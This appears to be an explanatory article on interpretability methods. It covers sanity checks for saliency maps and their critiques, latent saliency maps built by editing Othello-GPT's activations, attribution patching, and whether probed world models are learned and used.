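The effect is easy to check on a single row of pixels with a three-weight filter. At each pixel, the filter (−2, 1, 2) adds −2 times the next pixel, the pixel itself, and 2 times the previous pixel. The last row of the table uses the same filter with all signs reversed.

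| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient with filter (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with filter (2, −1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

(The row of pixels continues with the same brightness on both sides.)

The two filters compute opposite things, but both maps highlight pixels 3 to 6, where the brightness changes. If a filter's weights are all positive, though, every unit stays on and the map is uniform. Still, an untrained network often produces a map with recognisable outlines.

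The example doesn't explain why guided backpropagation failed and the gradient passed, because the two methods give identical maps for this network. It has only one ReLU layer, and the signal reaching that layer from the output is always positive. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen when layers are stacked. For guided backpropagation, they cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even in a network with random weights.

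### The input as a factor in the map

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply something that depends on the weights by something that doesn't. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows this most clearly. Its slope is $w$ everywhere on the path from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input, so

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, w_i.$$

(Adebayo and colleagues print half this value. That must be a slip, because the scores would then add up to only half of $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$.)

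With a black baseline and random weights, the map is the image multiplied by noise. Black pixels get a score of zero, and bright pixels tend to get large scores of either sign, so a picture of only the absolute values still shows the shape of the bird. To check this explanation, the researchers multiplied the same image by two random vectors and compared the products. The structure of the image dominated, especially for mostly black images.

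Two Google researchers who had helped develop integrated gradients made the same point in reply to the workshop paper. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, traced the high similarity on MNIST to two choices in the analysis, which were dropping the signs and counting the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black and score zero for any network. If two maps share a proportion $p$ of zeros and their other scores are positive and unrelated, their rank correlation for a large image works out as

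$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2},$$

which is 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. This agrees with their simulation, where two random vectors with half their entries at zero correlated above 0.8.

After excluding the black pixels, Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation of about 0.4 between the unsigned maps of the trained and the randomised network. Multiplying the same images by unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42, so nearly all of the remaining correlation comes from the input factor. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. The attribution scores also add up to less as more of the network is randomised, because its score for the original label drops. Rescaling the heatmap to a fixed brightness range hides this decline.

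The two groups largely agree on the numbers, since the full paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports the drop in the signed correlation. They disagree about what counts as the explanation. If it is the list of signed scores, integrated gradients depends on the weights, but if it is the picture that people look at, an analyst could mistake an untrained network's map for a trained network's. Sundararajan and Taly concede that visualisation needs more work and don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

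Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the effect of the input factor by computing integrated gradients with and without it. For an Inception network with randomised weights, SSIM was about half as high without the factor, and the maps looked random from the third step on. They recommend comparing both versions, which seems sensible because it takes almost no extra computation.

They also ran the weight test on text, with a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The maps changed at once, with or without the input factor, and their median cosine similarity to the original map was near zero. Their explanation is that a token's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, where positive and negative terms cancel, and that embeddings have no visible structure like the outline of an object.

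They conclude from this that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. That may be right about what people see, but the comparison is uneven because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they computed the signed rank correlation for images, it also fell to about zero after the first step, so by that measure the difference between images and text nearly disappears.

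### Is the method blind, or is the right map the same?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a more basic objection. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. Even a random network's output depends mainly on the digit, so a correct map for that network would highlight the digit too. If the trained and random networks' maps look alike, the saliency method may be insensitive to the weights, or both maps may be correct. ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the centre, could have the same problem.

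They describe this as confounding. The task determines which trained model researchers compare with the random one, and it also determines which images they use. Their remedy is to average over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random model. In practice, this means adding tasks for which the correct map must differ from that of a random network. They designed three:

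- They deleted the bottom half of every other MNIST digit, on average, and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, so the network had to ignore the other picture. It reached about 77% accuracy.

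Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, as did the plain gradient. On the pairs of pictures, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the model's weights. But it consists of example maps, without a measure of similarity, and covers only two methods. The original finding still matters because, whatever the reason, guided backpropagation produces much the same picture for an ordinary single-object classifier whether or not the classifier has been trained.

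The architecture matters as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested networks that draw a box around each object and name it. They applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three detectors. They then rated by eye how far the maps for 15 images changed under random weights, on a scale that goes up to 7:

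| Detector | Guided backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The ratings differ more between detectors than between methods. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, the random network's guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern, which kept SSIM high even though it had moved across the image.

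The paper's text says that all methods pass the weight test for detectors, but its captions say that Faster R-CNN fails it. The label test used only one detector, trained on images of marine debris, and every method passed. Because the study used so few images and a subjective scale, it mainly supports its own advice to repeat the tests for each combination of model and method.

### Problems with the test itself

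The calibration against random noise has an awkward consequence. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would score close to zero on all four measures, and so would do as well as possible in the weight test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, analyse this for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in the two maps, the measure is a product of two factors. One compares the average scores of the patches, and the other is

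$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which leaves only $c$ at the top of the fraction and makes the similarity very small.

The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their low similarity. An edge detector gets the worst possible result and a noise generator nearly the best, although neither uses the model.

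Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. The lower layers are still trained, so if they ignore a pixel, the whole network does too. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the group of small activations has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution.

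To illustrate this, they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and randomised the rest with five different seeds. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score back through the layers. Both before and after randomisation, the maps highlighted features such as faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not the surface of a lake.

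Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, resetting one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the model's behaviour changed so little, a large change in the map would have been wrong. These arguments are weaker once the cascade has randomised every layer, and guided backpropagation's maps still hardly changed at that point.

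The paper started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. A method that had failed the weight test did better on a blurring test than methods that had passed it. For the blurring test, Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, and blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest. Blurring the regions picked out by guided backpropagation and LRP lowered the class score much more than blurring those picked out by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

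The two results don't have to conflict, because the tests measure different things. If most trained classifiers rely on the edges of the central object, a method that marks those edges can do well in a blurring test without depending much on the weights. Even an edge detector might do quite well. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes, but recommend using the weight test only to decide whether the weights have any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

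### Attempts at a repair

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test, which is also called the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of these, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes some of the noise. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained features remain below the random layers.

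With this version, gradients and SmoothGrad looked less sensitive to the weights than before, while guided backpropagation hardly changed, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless much of the noise remains after averaging, noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

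The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map $e$ into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. It then does the same for the map $\hat{e}$ of the fully randomised network and reports the relative increase:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

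The idea is that a random network has less information to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. This measure avoids the bias towards noisy methods and needs only two maps per image. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are, so $q$ would still be 0 if randomisation moved every score to a different pixel.

In the new test, guided backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. None of the ten methods was consistently best, and random scores, included as a lower bound, did not always come last.

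Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether their results are stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Over 16 combinations of datasets, networks and sets of methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the two new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. One of the new versions was best every time, but often by less than the variation between runs. None of the three versions seems reliable enough to support a ranking.

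By their account, the maps from all the methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods pass the test of whether the weights matter at all. This contradicts the 2018 conclusion but not necessarily the 2018 measurements, because a map can change and still look very similar, and nobody has established how much change is enough.

### What passing establishes

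A pass shows that the weights affect the map on the kind of images in the test, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and present the noise as a saliency map. It would pass both tests, because any change to the weights would change the whole map, but its maps would explain nothing. Real methods can also pass without being informative. Plain gradients passed, but in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, neither plain gradients nor any other method reliably predicted how a model responds to changes in single pixels of an image.

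A user learns more from a failure than from a pass, but only about a particular combination of method, model and task. In the X-ray example, if the guided backpropagation map looks the same for an untrained network, it gives a doctor no evidence about what the trained network has learned about bones. Anyone with access to a model's weights can run this check before relying on a map, since it needs only a randomised copy of the model and one more map per image.

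Adebayo and colleagues intended their tests as this kind of preliminary check, not a final verdict on existing methods. Slides from a 2024–25 University of Cambridge course similarly present them as a simple way to find out whether a method depends on training.

Some researchers instead build this dependence into the model. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) restrict an image transformer so that its class score is a sum of one contribution per image patch. The map consists of these contributions, so it is part of the computation that produces the prediction and must depend on the weights. They measure map quality mainly by inserting and deleting highly scored patches.

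Even in this model, a patch's contribution depends partly on the rest of the image, because attention weighs the patches against one another.

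## How is a prediction attributed to the squares of a decoded board?

A latent saliency map applies occlusion to the squares of the board. No change to the transcript can recolour D4 alone, so Li and colleagues change the square's colour in Othello-GPT's internal representation partway through a run. The network then completes its prediction from the edited representation.

### How to recolour a square

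The edit relies on probes. Li and colleagues train one for each of the 64 squares, on the activation $x$ at the latest move, and repeat this at every layer. A probe is itself a small network with two matrices, and it outputs a probability for each of the three states black, white and empty:

$$p_\theta(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\, x)\big).$$

While a probe is in training, its matrices change and the activations stay as they are. An edit does the reverse. Suppose the probe for D4 reads black and the researcher wants it to read white. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to white, so it starts out large. Gradient descent now moves the activation in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, with step size $\alpha$:

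$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}.$$

After several such steps the probe reads D4 as white.

It is easier to see what a step adds to the activation if the probe has only one matrix, with one vector $w_c$ for each state $c$. The probe then computes its probabilities $p_c$ from the products $w_c \cdot x$, and a step towards the target state $t$ works out as

$$x' = x + \alpha\Big(w_t - \sum_c p_c\, w_c\Big).$$

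While the probe assigns a probability near 1 to D4 being black, each step adds roughly $\alpha(w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{black}})$. Once the probability of white is near 1, the step is close to zero and the edit effectively stops. The same formula holds for the two-matrix probe, except that each $w_c$ depends on which of the probe's ReLUs are active, so the step's direction can change from one step to the next.

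A single activation encodes all 64 squares, so an edit meant for D4 could also recolour its neighbours. Li and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for changes to the other squares and tried ten weights from 0 to 0.9, but the penalty didn't clearly help. The optimiser, step size and number of steps also made little difference.

### Why one layer is not enough

Suppose someone edits only layer 4. Each transformer layer adds to the existing activation, so the recoloured D4 is still present when layer 5 starts. But layer 5 also reads the unedited activations at earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board, and attention can bring that information back to the latest position. In one of the paper's games, the researchers recoloured a disc at layer 5, and at layer 6 the probe decoded the old colour again.

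They therefore edit the activation at layer 4, run layer 5, edit the result, and continue up to layer 8, editing only at the latest move. In the game just mentioned, the later layers stopped restoring the old colour after repeated edits.

After C5 the transcript has only one move, so there are no earlier positions to read from. Two other explanations could still apply. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They hypothesize that the network may keep using information that earlier layers wrote into the activation, or that it may repair its computation after an edit, as some language models do.

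The starting layer is a compromise. Editing the first layers is risky because they don't yet represent the board reliably, but if the edits start very late, the network has too little computation left to work out new moves. For their maps, Li and colleagues start at layer 4, which they call the best choice in their main text, though they name layer 5 in an appendix. Only a linear readout follows layer 8, so the last edit can shift the prediction without further computation about the new board.

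### From edits to a map

The rest of the algorithm is short:

1. Run the network normally and record the probability $p_0$ of the move to be explained.
2. For each square $s$, run it again with that square recoloured and record the new probability $p_s$ of the same move.
3. Give the square the score $S_s = p_0 - p_s$.

Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient gives an example in which the model predicts D6. To score D4, which is white, the researchers turn it black while the model runs and subtract the new probability of D6 from the old one. A positive score means the square's present state supports the predicted move.

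According to the essay, the method scores only occupied squares, by flipping them to the other colour. The target square therefore gets no score, although the move would be illegal if that square weren't empty.

A probability can't fall below zero, so no score can exceed $p_0$. If a position has ten legal moves and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the highest possible score is 0.1. Raw scores from different positions are therefore hard to compare unless one divides them by $p_0$.

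For the picture, Li and colleagues subtract the board's mean score from each square's score and colour the squares from blue (low) to red (high). A blue square has a below-average score but may still support the move.

### The position after C5, square by square

The numbers in this example are calculated from the rules of Othello, not measured from Othello-GPT. The calculation assumes an ideal model that reads the board correctly, uses nothing else, and gives every legal move the same probability. It is White's turn, and the legal moves are C4, C6 and E6, so C4 starts with a probability of 1/3.

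| Square and its new colour | White's legal moves afterwards | Probability of C4 | Score | Score minus the mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4, white | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| E4, black | none | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| C5, white | C4, C6, E3, E6, F5 | 1/5 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| D5, white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 | 1/5 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| E5, white | B5, C3, C4, C6 | 1/4 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

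The two highest scores belong to D4 and E4, the discs that make C4 legal and that the input-level map could not score.

The other three discs do not affect whether C4 is legal. Flipping them gives White additional moves, so the total probability is split among more moves and C4 gets less of it. The scores correctly measure how far the probability falls, but they are misleading if read as reasons for the move's legality. Even for this ideal model, D4 and E4 receive only about two thirds of the total score.

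Subtracting the mean happens to hide the problem here by making the three scores negative, but only if the mean leaves out the empty squares. Li and colleagues mention only the mean of the board. If the 59 empty squares count as zeros, the mean is 0.016 and all five discs keep positive scores.

The row for E4 needs the extra assumption that the network gives C4 no probability. Once E4 is black, White has no disc and neither player can move, so the ideal model has no legal move to assign probability to, but a real network's probabilities still add up to one. None of the five altered boards can arise in a game, since there are always four black discs and one white disc after the first move. The scores therefore describe how a network responds to boards that were absent from its training, which is one reason to test the edits separately before relying on the map.

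The five scores add up to 1.02, about three times the probability they are meant to explain. Each square's score comes from its own comparison, whereas integrated gradients would divide a fixed total among the squares. C4 depends on both D4 and E4 having their present colours, so each receives the full 1/3.

One can also ask why the model does not predict a particular move. White can't play D6 in this position, so the ideal probability of D6 is 0. It rises to 1/5 if D4 turns white, because D6 would then outflank D5. The score of D4 for D6 is therefore −0.2, and all other discs score 0. In this case the map correctly shows that the black disc on D4 is the obstacle.

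### The published maps

Li and colleagues drew latent saliency maps for the top-ranked moves of both their models. In the maps of the synthetic model, which was trained on random legal games, the squares that make the move legal score higher than almost all others. These squares hold the outflanked discs and the disc at the far end of the row. The essay shows eight of these maps and suggests that a person who didn't know Othello could perhaps work out the rule from them.

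The maps of the championship model, which learned from expert games, are more complex. The squares that matter for legality usually score high here too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues find this plausible because expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board. They take the difference between the two sets of maps as a sign that the method detects real properties of each model.

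The comparison is visual, and the paper doesn't report how much of the total score falls on the squares that matter for legality, either for single maps or averaged over many games. The difference could also come from the probes, which are less accurate on the championship model, with an error rate of 9.4% at best against 1.7% for the synthetic model. Edits based on them may therefore be less precise and could affect the prediction in ways unrelated to the intended square. That would spread the scores across the board even if the model used only a few squares.

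The differences could still come from strategy. A useful test would compare the two models in the same positions and measure the share of the score on legality squares. As the example after C5 shows, the benchmark for this share shouldn't be 100%, even for a perfect model of the rules.

### One vector instead of a search

The gradient edit has to search for a new activation every time. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way by describing the board from the point of view of the player to move. Their probes distinguish *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, instead of black, white and empty as in Li and colleagues' probes. After C5, White is to move, so E4 is *mine* and the four black discs are *yours*. With these labels, a probe with a single matrix is enough, and each state of each square has one direction $d$ in activation space.

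To turn D4 white, one pushes the activation in the direction for "D4 is mine":

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha d.$$

Nanda and colleagues make this addition at every layer. A single addition replaces several steps of gradient descent and changes the predicted moves about as reliably. It resembles the first step of the gradient edit through a one-matrix probe, but it doesn't stop automatically when the probe outputs the new colour, so the researcher has to choose $\alpha$. A vector that is too long can push the activation far beyond anything the network normally computes. *MetaOthello* (2026), which uses the same kind of edit to study transformers with more than one world model, notes that editing all layers has the strongest effect but may change too much.

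*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* points out that a researcher can also change several squares by adding their vectors, because the edits are additions.

The *empty* direction can also be used to erase a disc, which can give a different map from flipping it. For the ideal model after C5, D4 and E4 keep their score of 0.33 if we erase them. But erasing D5 makes C6 illegal, which leaves only two legal moves and raises C4 to 1/2, so the score of D5 changes from 0.13 to −0.17. The same happens with E5, whose removal makes E6 illegal. Erasing C5 changes nothing, so its score drops to 0. A latent saliency map depends on the replacement, just like occlusion on pixels or words, but the options for a square are few and easy to name.

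Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used a third kind of edit to draw a latent saliency map. They trained their own 8-layer Othello model and a linear probe $L$, then learned an approximate inverse of $L$ that turns a chosen board $s'$ into an activation $z'$ with $L(z') = s'$. They flipped one disc at a time, editing only layer 6, and recorded the change in the chosen move's logit, its score before the network converts scores into probabilities.

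In their map, a square is bright, with a positive value, if flipping it would make an illegal move legal, and dark, with a negative value, if flipping it would make a legal move illegal. The signs are the opposite of those in Li and colleagues' score, which measures the drop rather than the change.

Editing a single layer was enough here, and the learned inverse may be part of the reason. A board has 64 × 3 = 192 probe outputs, whereas the activation has 512 numbers, so many different activations fit the same board. The inverse returns one of them and may change more than the intended square. The standard was also lower, since moving one logit in the right direction is easier than producing a whole new set of legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues report that such edits work only at certain layers, and they call the map a qualitative demonstration.

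Using logits could remove the three misleading scores. If a network gives each legal move about the same logit no matter how many there are, flipping C5, D5 or E5 would leave the logit of C4 unchanged. However, adding the same constant to all 60 logits doesn't change any probability, so a logit can change without affecting the prediction. Comparing the logit of C4 with that of another move that stays legal would avoid both problems.

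### A gradient for all squares at once

With the linear edit, a latent saliency map starts to look like an ordinary gradient map. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted move as a function of the activation at one layer, and let $d$ now include the step size $\alpha$. For a small edit,

$$p(x + d) \approx p(x) + d \cdot \nabla p(x),$$

and therefore

$$S = p(x) - p(x + d) \approx -\,d \cdot \nabla p(x).$$

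If the edit covers several layers, the right-hand side is a sum with one such term per layer. A single backward pass computes the gradients at all these layers, and each square then needs only a few dot products.

The same backward pass also gives an input gradient. It can stop at layer 4 for the map over squares, but must continue to the move embeddings for an input-level map. After C5, the gradient has 512 entries in either place. At the input, they combine into one score for C5. At layer 4, the probe's directions for D4, E4 and the other discs turn them into five separate scores. The additional information comes from these directions, which have a known meaning on the board.

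Li and colleagues note this connection when they compare their maps with TCAV, an earlier method that measures the slope of a model's output along directions that represent human concepts.

The first-order scores also share a weakness with input gradients, because they describe only small changes and a flipped disc is a large one. Suppose a network stores the colour of D4 as a number $t$, with $t = 1$ for black and $t = -1$ for white, and computes the probability of C4 as

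$$p(t) = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10t}}.$$

This is almost exactly 1/3 at $t = 1$ and almost 0 at $t = -1$, as it should be. But the curve is flat at both ends:

| How the score of D4 is computed | Score |
|---|---|
| Change $t$ from 1 to −1 and run the model again | 0.333 |
| Gradient at $t = 1$ | 0.0003 |
| Gradient and curvature at $t = 1$ | 0.003 |
| Gradient and curvature at five points along the way | 0.287 |

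The gradient misses nearly all of D4's effect. It can also overestimate an effect. At $t = 0.1$, where the curve is steep, the same change of −2 in $t$ gives a first-order score of 1.31, although the score from an actual edit cannot exceed $p_0$, which is 0.24 there. The first-order score is also proportional to the length of $d$, so it doubles when $\alpha$ doubles, whereas the score from an actual edit levels off once the probability has fallen to zero.

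Researchers who study language models have found similar errors. They often use a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with the activation from a different prompt, because this saves time. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that the estimates are decent for small parts of the network, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the full activation at a position, which contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. The latent saliency map changes this full activation, but only along the direction of one square, so the accuracy of a gradient estimate might fall somewhere in between.

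*AtP* (2024) traces some of the missed effects to saturation in attention, where the weights barely respond to small changes. It proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated with actual effects for the connections between a network's components and finds a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the actual effects.

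The curvature rows in the table follow a correction by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the estimated change in an output $M$:

$$M(x + d) - M(x) \approx d \cdot \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For larger edits, they divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps this reduced the error by up to 82% on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a warning score. A value near 1 or above means that the estimate may be badly wrong. In the D4 example this score is 10, so it would flag the error even though the one-step correction barely reduces it.

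Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a first-order map takes the equivalent of three forward passes, however many squares it covers. The intervention map takes one normal run plus one edited run per disc. That makes 6 runs after C5 and about 60 near the end of a game, which is still little compute for an 8-layer network. The gradient edit also needs several steps through the small probes, but the edited runs can skip the layers before layer 4.

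The speed-up is much larger when there are many more variables to test. Nanda calculates that it is about 30,000-fold for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. Nanda recommends using the gradients to find promising candidates to check with real interventions. These checks catch squares whose effect the gradient overestimates, but a saturated square like D4 in the example would never be among the candidates.

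Zhang and Wang's warning score could find such squares, but it requires an extra backward pass for each one. On an Othello board, recolouring the square and running the model again takes less compute and gives the actual drop in probability.

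## Does the model compute and use the board that a probe reads out?

A latent saliency map relies on edits that change what a probe reads, and a strong enough edit can make a probe read almost anything. When an edit changes the colour of D4 and the probability of C4 drops, the drop explains the prediction only if Othello-GPT had computed the colour of D4 from the moves and used it to predict C4.

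### Learned, emergent and causal world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn these requirements into definitions. In their notation, $f_1$ computes the activations $Z$ from the moves $X$, $f_2$ computes the output $Y$ from the activations, and the probe $g$ reads the board $M$ from $Z$.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. For a linear probe, this means that no linear function $h$ of the moves satisfies

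$$h = g \circ f_1.$$

Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear directions for gender, or for the relation between a country and its capital, so finding such directions in a network doesn't prove that the network learned them. Physical data can have the same problem. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a system with $n$ variables.

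In Othello, the empty squares don't meet the condition. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token is missing from the transcript, so a linear function of the moves can detect it. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention step. The network has to work out only the colours of the occupied squares.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output either. A network trained to label the sentiment of a review must represent sentiment somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising. The Othello board meets this condition. After the openings C5 and D6, White has the same three legal moves, although the discs stand on different squares. The ideal output is therefore the same for both openings, and no function of it, however complicated, could recover the board.

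A network can meet both conditions and still ignore its world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations that consist of two parts, where one part contains a world model and $f_2$ reads only the other. They call a world model *causally complete* if the output depends on the activations only through $M$, so that some function $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ satisfies

$$f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g.$$

They don't expect to find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT. A weaker condition concerns only some aspect $A$ of the output, which a function $h: Y \to A$ extracts. The world model is *causal* if

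$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g,$$

provided that this aspect varies at all. The neuron that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews is an example. Fixing it at 0 made the network write negative text and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text, but the neuron doesn't determine the next character. For Othello-GPT, $A$ can be the set of moves that the network treats as legal, and $\varphi_2$ is then the rulebook.

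High accuracy on the task can't replace these conditions. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table, but few people would say it has a model of the game.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Among the first probes for the synthetic model, Li and colleagues' two-matrix probes misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, while linear probes for black, white and empty misclassified more than 20% at every layer. So the network seemed to store the board in a form that no linear function could read.

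Nanda and colleagues' labels *mine* and *yours*, relative to the player to move, resolve the puzzle. The researchers measured the accuracy at eight successive points in the network, using 1,000 games that the probes had not seen:

| Probe | First point | Third | Fifth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Two matrices, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
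| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of a square at that stage of the game gives 61.8%.

A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$. Suppose a linear score $am + bt + c$ were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc would require

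$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

which add up to $c > 0$. The two cases with a white disc would require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c < 0,$$

which add up to $c < 0$. No choice of numbers satisfies all four. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can read each of them but not the absolute colour. A two-matrix probe can multiply them.

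The 75% in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would score about 73%. About 47% of the squares are empty, averaged over a 60-move game.

The rules treat both players alike, so with the relative coding of *mine* and *yours*, the same computation can find the legal moves for either side. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the player's own earlier moves or only to the opponent's, switching between the odd and even positions of the transcript at every turn.

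This coding depends on whose turn it is. If the network gets the turn wrong, *mine* and *yours* swap across the whole board. This could happen after a pass, which the transcript doesn't record. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the synthetic model's top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of all positions and 98.67% of positions after a pass, so the model usually gets the turn right even after a pass.

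### How much do the moves already give away?

Even 99% accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Many discs keep the colour they had when they were placed, so a guess that ignores flips would still get much of the board right. Garg compares probes with this kind of guess in a single-author preprint from October 2026.

The *floor* is the best accuracy that a set of ordinary classifiers reaches from a simple description of the input. The *ceiling* is the accuracy possible with the full input, which is exactly 1 for Othello because the moves determine the board. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and Garg reports the share of it that a probe recovers:

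$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A negative share means the probe does worse than the simple description. Garg took 1,000 random legal games, chose eight positions from each, and computed floors from three increasingly detailed descriptions, none of which simulates a flip. The linear probes had an accuracy of 0.74 for black/white and 0.99 for mine/theirs (Garg's name for mine/yours).

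| Description of the input | Floor, black/white | Share recovered by linear probe | Floor, mine/theirs | Share recovered by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also the latest moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The last description amounts to a board on which discs never flip. The linear black/white probe is less accurate than this description, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe gets 99% of squares right. This closes 92% of the gap between the description's accuracy and 100%, a large share given that the description leaves out only the effect of flips.

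Garg's two-matrix probe for black/white recovers only 45% of the headroom, but this probably reflects the probe more than the network. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and it reached 89% accuracy. A probe with the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reached would recover about 91% of the headroom, assuming the two sets of test positions are similarly difficult.

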